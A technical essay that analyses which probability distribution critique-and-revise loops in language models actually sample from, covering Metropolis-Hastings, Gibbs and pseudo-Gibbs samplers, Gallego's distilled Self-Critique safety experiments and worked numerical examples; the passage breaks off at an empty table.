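# What distribution critique-and-revise loops in language models sample from

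## The loop, its intended target and the tools for checking it

A critique-and-revise loop is meant to improve a language model's output. The model drafts a response to a prompt. A critic, often the same model under different instructions, comments on the draft, and a reviser rewrites it using the comment. The cycle can run once or many times. Developers use such loops to remove harmful content from answers or to repair faulty reasoning, and some train a model on the results. Self-Refine (2023) and Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) are two widely known versions.

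A language model normally picks its words at random, according to probabilities that it computes, so one prompt can yield many different responses. A probability distribution, which lists every possible response with its probability, fully describes the model's behaviour on that prompt. A loop replaces this distribution with another one, and the new distribution determines how often a harmful answer still gets through.

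*Distilled Self-Critique of LLMs with Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2023) describes a critique-and-revise loop as a Markov chain sampler whose output follows the model's own distribution reweighted by the exponential of a reward. If that description is right, refining answers one at a time produces the same distribution as an ideal fine-tuning run, and known theorems cover the loop's behaviour. Checking whether those theorems' conditions hold requires precise definitions of the loop, its target distribution and the chain that is supposed to reach it.

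### One round, step by step

For a fixed prompt, x is the draft, c is the critique and x' is the revision. The base distribution p(x) is the probability that the model gives response x when it answers once and does not revise. The generic loop runs as follows.

1. Draw a draft x from p.
2. Show x to the critic and draw a critique c.
3. Show x and c to the reviser and draw a revision x'.
4. Compute an acceptance probability. With that probability x' replaces x; otherwise x stays.
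5. Go back to step 2, or stop and return the current x.

Steps 2 and 3 together define the revision kernel K(x'|x), the probability that one round of critique and rewriting turns x into x', before any decision about acceptance. Many different critiques can lead to the same rewrite, so K adds up over all of them:

K(x'|x) = Σ Pr(c|x) Pr(x'|x, c), summed over every possible critique c.

Running the loop only requires sampling from K, which takes two model calls per sample. Computing K(x'|x) for a particular pair of responses is much harder, because it requires summing over every comment the critic might have written.

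Loops in use differ at three points of this scheme. Some have no step 4 and take every revision, as Self-Refine does, while others use a reward score to decide. Some start each round with only the prompt and the current response in context, while others keep all the earlier drafts and critiques, so the next revision depends on the whole history. Some stop after a fixed number of rounds, others when the critic has no more complaints or when the text stops changing. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) tests whether the text has stopped changing by measuring the edit distance between consecutive versions (the number of single-character changes that turn one into the other, scaled for length), and stops the loop once this distance stays small. Small edits suggest that the text is stable but don't measure its quality, so the study also uses an outside judge.

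### The distribution the loop is meant to reach

Suppose a developer has a reward r(x), a number that is higher for better responses, and wants a new distribution q over responses with a high average reward. If the developer maximises only that average, the best q puts all its probability on the single response with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and point out that it happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

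The usual remedy comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model on human comparisons of texts and then tune the language model to score well on it. They add a penalty for moving away from the base distribution:

J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − β Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ), both sums over all responses x.

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive when they differ. The number β > 0 sets how much the average reward must rise to offset a given divergence from p.

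Finding the best q takes a few lines. Define

π(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) exp(r(x)/β).

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x) = β log( π(x)/p(x) ) + β log Z. Put this into J(q). The terms in log p(x) cancel, and what remains is

J(q) = β log Z − β Σ q(x) log( q(x) / π(x) ).

The first term does not depend on q. The second is β times the KL divergence of q from π, which is zero when q = π and positive otherwise. So π is the unique optimum. It is the reward-tilted posterior, the distribution that the sampling account assigns to the loop. The identity is older than language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it again for agents that take many steps and notes that it was already known in the literature on control as inference.

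The word "posterior" comes from a second way of reading the formula. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood (the probability of the observed evidence if the hypothesis were true), then rescales the products to sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable for optimality and let exp(r(x)) be the probability of "yes" given x, with β = 1. The prior is p, the evidence is "yes", and the rescaled product, the posterior, is π. Because exp(r(x)) can't be a probability if the reward exceeds zero, they assume that it never does. Any rewards that have a maximum can meet this condition if the maximum is subtracted from all of them. The subtraction multiplies every factor exp(r(x)/β) by the same constant, which Z absorbs. The factor must still be nonnegative, and "likelihood" here will mean only that nonnegative factor, exp(r(x)/β).

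The evidence that a response is optimal is assumed, not observed. Whoever picks r and β decides in advance how many times more weight a good response should get than a bad one, and Bayes' rule only applies that choice. Korbak and colleagues draw a useful distinction between modelling (choosing the target distribution) and inference (getting samples from it). A loop can fail at modelling, by sampling faithfully from a target that nobody should want, or at inference, by missing a sensible target.

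### Three responses

For example, suppose a prompt invites a harmful answer and the model has three possible responses: A is harmful, B is a bland refusal, and C is safe and helpful. Let β = 1, and let the reward be 0 for A and log 4 ≈ 1.39 for both B and C.

| Response | Base probability | Likelihood | Product | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmful | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 3/11 ≈ 27% |
| B, bland refusal | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 2/11 ≈ 18% |
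| C, safe and helpful | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 6/11 ≈ 55% |

The products add up to Z = 2.2, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. The reward changes the ratio between two responses' probabilities only if their scores differ, so B and C, which have the same reward, keep their one-to-three ratio from the base distribution in the target.

The harmful response keeps 27% of the probability in the target distribution. This distribution maximizes the objective J, so the 27% is not a result of sampling error. J equals log 2.2 ≈ 0.79 at the target and about 0.55 at the base distribution. Dropping A entirely and keeping B and C at one to three gives J ≈ 0.47, which is lower than the base distribution's value because, at β = 1, the penalty for moving so far from p outweighs the gain in reward. A smaller β reduces the weight of the penalty. With β = 1/2, the likelihoods of A, B and C become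 1, 16 and 16, and their target probabilities become roughly 9%, 23% and 69%.

With three responses, drawing from the target is trivial. With real text, Z is a sum over every possible response, so one can neither compute Z nor draw exactly from π, as Faria and Smith (2025) state in *Sample, Don't Search*. One workaround is to draw many independent drafts from p and weight each by its likelihood, but they note that this does badly when the base model rarely produces a high-reward response, because the drafts then contain few such responses to put weight on. Another approximation is fine-tuning, which searches for network weights whose distribution is close to π. This takes considerable compute, and the same weights have to work for every prompt. A third option is a Markov chain, which starts from an ordinary draft and changes it step by step, in the hope that the chain's long-run behaviour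 matches π.

### Markov chains and where they settle

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Here the states are responses, and P(x'|x) is the probability that one full round, including the acceptance step, takes the loop from x to x'. If the loop accepts every revision, P = K. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) models repeated paraphrasing and translation in this way. The process is Markovian because each call to the model receives only a fixed prompt template and the previous output.

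A distribution π is stationary for the chain if one more round leaves it unchanged:

π(x') = Σ π(x) P(x'|x), summed over all x, for every x'.

*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) treats a loop of verification and refinement on a reasoning problem as a chain with two states, "correct" and "incorrect". Let f be the probability that a round fixes a wrong solution and s the probability that it spoils a right one. In the stationary distribution, rounds fix solutions as often as they spoil them, so the share of correct solutions is f/(f + s). If a round fixes 10% of wrong solutions and spoils 5% of right ones, for example, the share settles at two thirds, regardless of the first draft. The gap to that limit shrinks by the factor |1 − f − s| = 0.85 each round, so it halves in a little over four rounds. The limit depends only on the reviser's probabilities of fixing and spoiling solutions, and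 no reward appears in the calculation.

A chain can have a stationary distribution and never converge to it. *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms* (Roberts and Rosenthal, 2004) gives two examples, each with three states and a uniform stationary distribution. In the first, states 1 and 2 lead to each other while state 3 leads only to itself, so a chain that starts at 1 never visits 3, and its long-run behaviour depends on where it began. In the second, 1 always leads to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 back to 1, so the state of a chain that starts at 1 is known with certainty after any given number of rounds.

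These cases cannot occur if the chain is irreducible and aperiodic. An irreducible chain can get from any state to any other in some number of rounds. An aperiodic chain does not move through separate groups of states in a fixed rotation. Both failures occur in language models. When Geng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B paraphrase a sentence repeatedly, always taking the most probable next word, it alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

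On a finite set of states, an irreducible and aperiodic chain has exactly one stationary distribution, and the distribution of the chain's state converges to it from any starting point. The standard measure of closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of responses. In the running example, the base distribution is 0.33 away from the target, all of it due to response A. The mixing time is the number of rounds needed for the distance to fall below some small threshold. The convergence theorem guarantees that the mixing time is finite but does not bound it.

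To show that a particular π is stationary, people usually check a stronger property, detailed balance:

π(x) P(x'|x) = π(x') P(x|x') for every pair x, x'.

Under π, moves from x to x' are then as frequent as moves back. This property, also called reversibility, implies stationarity. Summing both sides over x turns the right-hand side into π(x'), since the probabilities of leaving x' or staying there add to one. Stationarity does not imply detailed balance, however. The three-state rotation above has a uniform stationary distribution but violates detailed balance, because the chain never moves from 2 to 1. So if a loop breaks detailed balance with respect to its target, the usual proof that it samples the target no longer applies, and one has to compute the loop's stationary distribution to check.

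### The Metropolis-Hastings rule

The Metropolis-Hastings rule takes a chain that has nothing to do with the target and corrects it, by rejecting some of its moves, until the target is stationary. The original version, from 1953, covered proposals that are as likely in one direction as in the other. W. K. Hastings extended it to general proposals in 1970. With the revision kernel K as the source of proposals, the rule is to accept a move from x to x' with probability

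α(x, x') = min( 1, π(x') K(x|x') / ( π(x) K(x'|x) ) ).

If the loop rejects x', the current draft x stays and counts as the state for the next round. When π is the reward-tilted posterior, the ratio inside the minimum is a product of three factors:

exp( (r(x') − r(x)) / β ) × p(x')/p(x) × K(x|x')/K(x'|x).

The first factor favours moves to a higher reward. The second compares the probabilities of the two responses under the base model. The third is the Hastings correction, which compensates for a reviser that is more likely to make some moves than their reverses. The method is practical only because the constant Z, which appears in both π(x') and π(x), cancels.

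The proof that π is stationary is short. Roberts and Rosenthal give it by way of detailed balance. Take two different responses x and x'. The chain goes from x to x' when the reviser proposes x' and the rule accepts it, so

π(x) P(x'|x) = π(x) K(x'|x) α(x, x') = min( π(x) K(x'|x), π(x') K(x|x') ).

The last expression is symmetric in x and x', so the flow from x to x' equals the flow from x' to x. This is detailed balance, and it implies that π is stationary. Rejections add only to the probability of staying put, and detailed balance is trivial when x' = x. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) writes out this added probability explicitly and also uses the rule to turn an easy-to-sample proposal into a chain with a reward-tilted target.

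In the running example, suppose each round ignores the current draft and draws a fresh response from p. Then K(x'|x) = p(x'), the second and third factors cancel, and the acceptance probability depends only on the reward. The loop accepts every proposed move from A to B or C and between B and C, but only a quarter of those from B or C to A. Under the target, moves from A to C have frequency 3/11 × 0.3 and moves from C to A have frequency 6/11 × 0.6 × 1/4. Both equal 0.9/11, as detailed balance requires.

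This chain also converges quickly. Starting from the base distribution, the probability of the harmful response falls from 60% to 42% after one round, then to 34% and 30%. After five rounds the three responses have probabilities of 27.9%, 18.0% and 54.1%, within one percentage point of the target. A bound in Roberts and Rosenthal predicts this speed. Each response has a smallest probability of being reached in one round, taken over all possible drafts. If these minimums add up to ε, the distance to the target after n rounds is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Here ε is 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.55, so each round multiplies both the bound and the actual distance by 0.45.

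### What the theorem requires of a loop

A redraw from the base model involves no critique or revision. When a critic and a reviser produce the proposals, K no longer equals p, so the cancellation that simplified the example no longer occurs.

The conditions on the proposals themselves look easy to meet. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), which uses a language model as the proposer in a Metropolis-Hastings chain, calls irreducibility and aperiodicity quite minimal conditions. Its own proposer meets them by design because it cuts the current text at a random position and rewrites everything after that point, so it can sometimes replace the whole text. A reviser told to remove harmful content is a different kind of proposer. Geng and colleagues warn that repeated rewriting is not guaranteed to be aperiodic or to have a single recurrent class of texts (a set that the chain eventually enters and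 then never leaves).

A good editor can be useless as a proposer if its revisions only go one way. Suppose the reviser can turn A into C but never C into A. Then K(A|C) = 0, so the Hastings correction is zero and the exact rule rejects every move from A to C, even though C is better.

The full ratio also requires numbers that a loop does not normally have. Zhang, Lian and Li (2026) faced this problem in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, which studies a setting close to critique and revision. A language model repeatedly revises a plain-English hypothesis about a data set, and the likelihood measures how well the hypothesis predicts a batch of examples. They state the Metropolis-Hastings ratio in full but keep only the likelihood factor, because they can evaluate neither the model's probability for a whole hypothesis nor its probability for a given revision. They acknowledge that this breaks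 exact detailed balance and describe their target as "close to, but not exactly, the posterior". Their supporting evidence is predictive accuracy. On a task where the model has to discover that a label depends on whether the sum of a number's digits is even, the accept-or-reject step raised accuracy by 22.2 percentage points. This is a good argument for filtering revisions, but filtering can raise accuracy without bringing the chain's distribution closer to the posterior.

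The remaining conditions are that the kernel stays the same from round to round and depends only on the current response, that the score yields a nonnegative likelihood, and that the loop runs for about as long as the mixing time. Which of these conditions does a real critique-and-revise loop meet, and what does it sample from when it fails one?

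## The claim that critique and revision form a Gibbs sampler

Gallego released distilled Self-Critique in December 2023, and it appeared in the Tiny Papers track of ICLR 2024. Its target distribution is the reward-tilted posterior with β = 1. Gallego treats critique and revision as the two halves of a Gibbs sampler, a Markov chain that redraws one variable at a time. For each prompt, the method runs as follows.

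1. The model reads a draft x and writes a critique c, a sample from p(c|x). The reward plays no part here.
2. The model uses the critique to write a revision. The distribution wanted at this step is proportional to p(x|c) exp(r(x)), but the model can only draw from p(x|c), so x' comes from there.
3. The revision replaces the draft with probability min(1, exp(r(x') − r(x))), which is supposed to supply the missing factor exp(r(x)).
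4. After one or more rounds, Gallego fine-tunes the original model on the accepted responses, so that it learns to write such text in a single pass.

Gallego claims that alternating steps 1 to 3 forms a Gibbs sampler for the joint distribution of responses and critiques, conditioned on high reward.

### What the experiments measured

The main experiment used adversarial prompts that ask for harmful content, such as instructions for insurance fraud. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo classified each response as unsafe (0) or safe (1), and the safety score is the average. Gallego ran one round of critique and revision on each of 478 training prompts, fine-tuned two sizes of the open model Stable Beluga on the results, and tested them on an unstated number of other prompts. For comparison, he also tried a system prompt that encourages safety, and self-critique while answering, with no reward or fine-tuning.

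| Safety score | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| With a safety prompt | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| With self-critique | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Distilled, every revision kept | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Distilled, with the acceptance step | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The 7B model's training data also improved a smaller model, Phi-1.5B. Its score rose from 0.19 to 0.73 without the acceptance step and to 0.90 with it.

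In a second task the prompts asked for negative film reviews and the loop tried to make them positive. A classifier rated the sentiment from 1 to 5. With 100 training prompts and again one round for each, the median rating went from 1 to 5, both with self-critique alone and after distillation. The third task was to write news stories without naming people. Gallego switched to Mistral 7B for it, because Stable Beluga's self-critiques were too poor, and split 189 samples into 80% for training and 20% for testing. The original model named 4.40 people per story on average, self-critique reduced this to 1.00, and distillation reduced it to 0.50 without the acceptance step and 0.35 with it. (The likelihoods in these experiments, 0 or 1 for safety and a negative count for names, bring problems of their own.)

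Filtering clearly helps. On the safety task it adds 25 points for the 7B model, 24 for the 13B model and 17 for Phi. Part of the gain may be specific to the classifier, since gpt-3.5-turbo both selected the training examples and scored the test outputs.

These numbers don't determine which distribution the loop samples from. In the running example with A (harmful), B (bland refusal) and C (safe and helpful), the target gives safe responses 73% of the probability. A model that gave B 73% of the time and never gave C would get the same safety score. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the safe responses keep their relative frequencies from the base model, as the target requires. Gallego doesn't report this comparison, so the Gibbs claim depends on the mathematical argument.

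### How a Gibbs sampler works

A Gibbs sampler draws from a joint distribution of several variables when drawing all of them at once is hard. It holds all but one of them fixed, redraws that one from its conditional distribution given the others, and then moves on to the next. Roberts and Rosenthal describe each such redraw as a Metropolis-Hastings step that the rule always accepts. With two variables x and c and a joint distribution π(x, c), the sampler proposes x' from π(x'|c), and the acceptance ratio is

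π(x', c) π(x|c) / ( π(x, c) π(x'|c) ) = 1,

because π(x, c) = π(c) π(x|c) and everything cancels. Each redraw leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so a sequence of redraws does too.

The joint distribution behind distilled Self-Critique is

π(x, c) = p(x) p(c|x) exp(r(x)) / Z.

Summing the joint distribution over all critiques gives the target π(x). Given x, the reward is constant, so the conditional distribution of the critique is p(c|x), and step 1 samples from it exactly. Given c, the conditional distribution of the response is proportional to p(x) p(c|x) exp(r(x)). By Bayes' rule, p(x) p(c|x) equals p(x|c) times a constant, so the response's distribution is proportional to p(x|c) exp(r(x)), which steps 2 and 3 are meant to sample from.

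Step 3 is also correct, provided that the reviser sees the critique and not the draft. The proposal x' then comes from p(x'|c), whatever x was, and the Metropolis-Hastings ratio for a fixed critique is

exp(r(x')) p(x'|c) p(x|c) / ( exp(r(x)) p(x|c) p(x'|c) ) = exp( r(x') − r(x) ).

Gallego's rule is complete in this case because of the same cancellation that made redrawing from the base model work in the running example.

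The reviser does see the draft, however. The revision prompt in the safety task begins "Please rewrite the assistant response to remove any and all harmful", which a model could not do without the draft. The sample outputs confirm that it has the draft. In one news story about a hiking trail, Mistral's self-critique version repeats the headline and the opening sentence word for word and replaces a named 28-year-old woman and her friends with "a group of three hikers". The proposal therefore depends on x as well as c, and the correct ratio needs a factor for the reverse edit. Given the anonymous story and a complaint about personal information, the reviser would almost never restore the woman's name, age and home city.

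A developer could fix this by hiding the draft from the reviser. The acceptance step would then be exact, but the loop would still not sample from the target distribution, because the reviser would still draw from the wrong p(x|c).

### What Bayes' rule requires of the reviser

The conditional p(x|c) in the derivation is the distribution of drafts that would have received critique c, but a reviser writes text that should no longer receive it.

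Suppose the critic's comment is always "harmful" for A and "fine" for B and C. Bayes' rule gives p(A|"harmful") = 1, because A is the only response that gets that comment. So a true Gibbs sampler must sample A again after "harmful". After "fine", it samples B with probability 1/4 and C with probability 3/4. The chain never leaves A and never reaches A from B or C. The acceptance step changes nothing, since B and C have the same reward. Starting from the base distribution, the chain still gives 60% harmful responses after any number of rounds. The target is stationary for this chain, but the chain does not converge to it because it is not irreducible.

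The sampler works with a less reliable critic. Suppose the critic labels A harmful with probability 0.9, and B and C with probability 0.1 each. The exact chain can now move between all three responses and converges slowly to the target. The harmful share is still 38% after five rounds, compared with 28% when each round redraws from the base model. A more accurate critic therefore hinders an exact Gibbs sampler, because the comment carries more information about the draft and ties the next response more closely to it.

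Gallego's own results allow a direct test. Take away the reward, and the joint distribution is p(x) p(c|x). If x comes from the base model, c from the critic and x' from the Bayes conditional, the distribution of x' is

Σ p(c) p(x'|c) = p(x'), summed over all critiques c,

which is the base distribution again. Self-critique without a reward should therefore leave the 7B model's safety score at 0.16, however many rounds it runs. The score went to 0.72. In the same way the 13B model's score should have stayed at 0.13, the median sentiment at 1 and the number of names at 4.40. Self-critique was useful in all these cases because the reviser did not draw from the conditional that the Gibbs argument needs.

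### When two conditionals have no joint distribution

One might reply that critic and reviser belong to some other joint distribution, with a different base. Statisticians call two conditional distributions compatible if at least one joint distribution produces both. *Towards a universal representation of statistical dependence* (2023) quotes the standard criterion, due to Arnold and Press in 1989. Write w(x|c) for the probability that the reviser writes x after critique c. The critic's p(c|x) and the reviser's w(x|c) are compatible if and only if

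- they are positive for the same pairs of x and c, and
- the ratio w(x|c)/p(c|x) equals a positive function of x divided by a positive function of c (with finite sums).

The error-free critic and a competent reviser violate the positivity condition, because the critic labels only A "harmful" and the reviser writes only B or C after reading that label.

With the less reliable critic all the probabilities can be positive, and the ratio condition decides. Since the critic treats B and C alike, they can count as one safe response. Comparing the ratio for harmful and safe responses after each of the two comments makes the unknown functions cancel. What remains is a condition on odds: the odds that the reviser writes A must be higher after "harmful" than after "fine" by the factor

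(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 81.

This factor depends only on the critic, so changing the base distribution cannot change it. It exceeds 1 for any critic that labels harmful text "harmful" more often than harmless text. The corresponding factor for the reviser is below 1 if the complaint makes it less likely to write harmful text. So no joint distribution has both this critic and this reviser as its conditionals.

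For example, suppose the reviser behaves as in the lower half of this table. The upper half shows what Bayes' rule requires under the base distribution p.

| | A, harmful | B, bland refusal | C, safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, after "harmful" | 93% | 2% | 5% |
| Bayes' rule, after "fine" | 14% | 21% | 64% |
| Reviser, after "harmful" | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Reviser, after "fine" | 20% | 10% | 70% |

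The reviser's odds of writing A are 1 to 9 after "harmful" and 1 to 4 after "fine", a factor of 4/9.

### Where the alternation settles instead

Alternating between incompatible conditionals still produces a Markov chain. Statisticians have studied such chains since 2000 because they arise whenever someone fits a separate model for each variable. In *Dependency Networks for Collaborative Filtering and Data Visualization*, Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues (2013, first published in 2000) predicted which television programmes people watch or which web pages they visit. They fitted one model per item to predict it from all the others, then combined the models by resampling each item's value in turn. Models fitted separately like this usually don't agree on a joint distribution.

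If all the conditional probabilities are positive and the variables have finitely many values, the chain still has a unique stationary distribution. *Definition and Basic Properties*, a chapter of the group's longer journal paper, gives this theorem but calls the procedure a pseudo-Gibbs sampler. It is "not itself a Gibbs sampler", because there is no joint distribution for it to sample. The chapter describes two of its properties as disturbing: the stationary distribution is likely to disagree with many of the conditionals that produced it, and it depends on the order in which the sampler visits the variables.

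The order of updates matters less with only two variables, such as a response and a critique. Kuo and Wang (2017) proved in *Pseudo-Gibbs sampler for discrete conditional distributions* that the chain then settles into alternating between two joint distributions, one after each kind of step. Each step keeps the distribution of the variable it conditions on and replaces the conditional distribution of the other, which moves the joint distribution to the nearest one (in KL divergence) that has the required conditional. Each response and each critique occurs equally often in both joint distributions, but the two distributions can pair them differently. Kuo and Wang (2024) test compatibility in *The Gibbs Sampler Revisited from the Perspective of Conditional Modeling* by checking whether the two joint distributions are the same, which happens exactly when the conditionals are compatible.

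In the running example, if the loop accepts every revision, the responses settle at 17.6% A, 19.6% B and 62.8% C. Just after a critique, 15.8% of response-comment pairs consist of a harmful response and the comment "harmful". Just after a revision, only 2.4% do, because most responses revised after that comment are not harmful. In a Gibbs sampler, the two percentages would be equal.

Adding the reward with Gallego's acceptance rule changes the response distribution to about 5% A, 18% B and 77% C, while the target is 27% A, 18% B and 55% C. The reviser in this calculation never sees the draft, so the acceptance step is exact for each critique, and all of the error comes from incompatibility. The error happens to reduce the share of harmful responses, so a developer might well prefer the result to the target. But the result depends on how this reviser responds to this critic, and the formula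 p(x) exp(r(x)) no longer predicts it.

No general formula gives the stationary distribution of a pseudo-Gibbs sampler with incompatible conditionals. *Discovering Inductive Bias with Gibbs Priors* (2022) describes this distribution as a compromise between the conditionals and says that characterising it is ongoing research. *Listening to the Noise* (2024) encounters the same problem in a sampler for removing noise of unknown strength from data. One of the sampler's two conditionals is exact or nearly exact, and a trained diffusion model replaces the other. This replacement changes the stationary distribution, and theory alone cannot determine the resulting error without detailed knowledge of the trained model.

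### Language models as Gibbs steps

In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) deliberately use a language model in a pseudo-Gibbs sampler. They describe an object by several variables, such as a cat's breed, age, coat and hours of sleep. The model first fills in all of them. The sampler then repeatedly picks one variable at random, deletes its value, puts the other variables into the prompt in random order and has the model fill in the blank.

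They state that the model's conditionals need not belong to any joint distribution. A natural candidate for the chain's stationary distribution is the one obtained by generating all the variables in one pass, in random order. They prove that the chain has this stationary distribution if the model's prediction for a variable does not depend on the order in which the prompt lists the others, and the joint probability does not depend on which variable comes last. They add that language models do not satisfy these conditions in general. The chain therefore settles on a different distribution, which they too call a compromise.

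This compromise can be better than the single pass. In one experiment, the model judged whether proposed answers were true, with up to 64 judgements per prompt. The sampler repeatedly removed one judgement and asked for it again given the rest. With 64 judgements, the sampler raised accuracy on GSM8K-Verification, a set of mathematical claims, from 79.2% for a single pass in random order to 88.8% with Llama-3.1-8B, and from 80.3% to 86.9% with the larger OLMo-3-32B. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the gains were 2.4 and 7 points. With only four judgements per prompt, the sampler did slightly worse than the single pass on TruthfulQA with OLMo.

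Choi and colleagues also tested the sampled distribution itself by asking Llama for random whole numbers from 0 to 99 and for draws from a normal distribution, two cases where the correct distribution is known. Requesting each number separately gave badly biased samples. A long list generated in one response had better proportions, but its entries depended on one another. Gibbs sampling, which resampled 16 numbers in turn, came closer to the correct proportions than separate requests did and left less dependence than the list. With the instruction-tuned version of Llama, the Gibbs samples kept some of the bias from tuning.

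These results support using language models as Gibbs steps, but for a task where every conditional requires the model to write whatever fits the other judgements or features, which are evidence about the missing one. If the model has the information that two questions are about the same star, writing what fits makes the answers consistent. When the prompt contains a critique, however, the response that fits best is the bad one being criticized.

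### How far the idealisation can be defended

The best defence of the Gibbs reading is that the conditionals only have to be nearly compatible. Heckerman and colleagues argued this for separately fitted models. They reasoned that if all the models are fitted to the same data, each should be close to a conditional of the true joint distribution, so the chain should settle near that distribution. The comparison looks promising for distilled Self-Critique because the critic and the reviser are the same network.

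However, small errors in the steps do not guarantee a small error in the result. In a chain that moves between correct and incorrect solutions, if each round fixes 0.1% of the wrong ones and spoils 0.1% of the right ones, half of the solutions are correct in the long run. Raising the spoiling rate by only 0.2 percentage points, to 0.3%, reduces the correct share to a quarter. Takabatake and Akaho (2026), in *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective*, point out this weakness in the original argument and prove a bound that avoids it. For any joint distribution q that one hopes to sample, the KL divergence of q's conditionals from those of the stationary distribution, averaged over the variables, is no larger than the average divergence of q's conditionals from those the sampler uses. So if the sampler's conditionals are nearly right for q, the stationary distribution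 has nearly the same conditionals as q. In their experiments on four data sets, the bound was at most about a third larger than the true value.

The theorem covers samplers that choose at random which variable to redraw. For two variables, Kuo and Wang's results imply that redrawing them in turn produces each response equally often, so the bound also applies to a critique-and-revise loop if the reviser sees only the critique and the loop accepts every revision. But the bound is too large to be reassuring. In the running example, with p(x) p(c|x) as the hoped-for distribution, it is about 0.57, while the largest bound in Takabatake and Akaho's experiments was 0.16. Using the same network for both steps does not help much when it is prompted to find faults in one step and remove them in the other.

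Two distributions can also have similar conditionals without being similar themselves. With the error-free critic, the base distribution and the target have identical conditionals. In both, "harmful" implies A, and after "fine" the odds of B to C are one to three. But one gives A a probability of 60% and the other 27%. The more accurate the critic, the less matching conditionals constrain the share of harmful responses.

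The defence works better for comments that would still apply to the revision. If the critic notes the draft's topic, intended reader or tone, and the reviser writes another text with those features, the reviser's distribution can be close to the Bayes conditional. Such a loop could be a reasonable approximate Gibbs sampler. It would explore alternatives to the draft, and any improvement would have to come from the reward.

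The Gibbs reading has one more use, as a recipe for a correct sampler. Because the critique is part of the chain's state, the acceptance ratio needs no sum over all the critiques that might have led to the revision. For a reviser that sees the draft, with w(x'|x, c) as its probability of writing x', the ratio is

exp( r(x') − r(x) ) × p(x') p(c|x') / ( p(x) p(c|x) ) × w(x|x', c) / w(x'|x, c).

Every term is the probability of a text after a prompt, so a developer with access to the model's word probabilities can compute it. The factor p(c|x') is the probability that the critic would make the same complaint about the revision, which is small when the revision succeeds. In the running example, where w depends only on the critique, a move from A to C after "harmful" gets a factor of 4 from the reward, 1/18 from the base probabilities and the critic together, and 1/4 from the reviser. The exact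 sampler therefore accepts this improvement with probability 1/18, while Gallego's rule always accepts it.

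## What the loop samples when acceptance looks only at reward

Gallego's acceptance rule compares only the rewards of the draft x and the revision x'. It accepts the revision with probability min(1, exp((r(x') − r(x))/β)), which omits the base-probability ratio and the Hastings correction, two of the three factors in the Metropolis-Hastings ratio. Several systems from 2026 use the same rule because they cannot compute the omitted factors. A short theorem gives the distribution this loop samples for a large class of revisers.

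A loop that accepts every revision converges to a stationary distribution if the revision kernel K is irreducible and aperiodic. This is the reviser's own distribution, μ, and it depends only on K, not on the first draft.

Now add reward-only acceptance, and suppose that K satisfies detailed balance with respect to μ, so that μ(x) K(x'|x) = μ(x') K(x|x') for every pair of responses. The loop then has the stationary distribution

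ν(x) = μ(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z', where Z' = Σ μ(x) exp(r(x)/β).

To prove this, take two different responses and multiply the weight of x by the probability of proposing x' and the probability of accepting it:

μ(x) exp(r(x)/β) K(x'|x) min( 1, exp((r(x') − r(x))/β) ) = μ(x) K(x'|x) × min( exp(r(x)/β), exp(r(x')/β) ).

Both factors on the right are symmetric in x and x', the first by assumption and the second by inspection. So the flows in the two directions are equal, and ν is stationary. With finite rewards every acceptance probability is positive, so the loop remains irreducible and aperiodic and converges to ν.

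Rudolf and Sprungk (2015), in *On a generalization of the preconditioned Crank-Nicolson Metropolis algorithm*, state the result for continuous spaces. Their target is a prior reweighted by a likelihood. If the proposal is reversible with respect to the prior, the acceptance probability depends only on the likelihoods of the current and proposed points. In their setting the designer builds a proposal to fit a given prior, whereas a critique-and-revise loop starts with a given reviser, whose own distribution μ takes the place of the prior.

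The loop therefore tilts μ, while the reward-tilted posterior tilts p. The difference amounts to a hidden change in the reward, because

μ(x) exp(r(x)/β) = p(x) exp( (r(x) + β log( μ(x)/p(x) )) / β ).

The loop samples the posterior for the reward plus β log(μ(x)/p(x)). The added term rewards responses to which the reviser gives more probability than the base model does, and penalises those to which it gives less.

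The bonus distorts the result even when the reviser is ideal. Suppose repeated revision alone produced the target, so that μ = π. Reward-only acceptance would multiply by the likelihood a second time and give p(x) exp(2r(x)/β), which is the target for half the intended β. In the running example, the harmful share would fall from the intended 27% to 9%. The exact rule would accept every revision and keep the harmful share at 27%.

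### A reviser that likes refusals

Suppose that in the running example the reviser sees the draft and tends to write the refusal, B:

| Draft | Revision A | Revision B | Revision C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Its own distribution is μ = (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), which satisfies detailed balance. Under μ, moves from A to B have frequency 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and moves from B to A have the same frequency, 0.7 × 0.1. The frequency is 0.02 each way between A and C and 0.07 each way between B and C, so the theorem applies. Multiplying μ by the likelihoods 1, 4 and 4 gives 0.1, 2.8 and 0.8, which add up to 3.7.

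| Response | Base p | Target | Reviser's own μ | Reward-only loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
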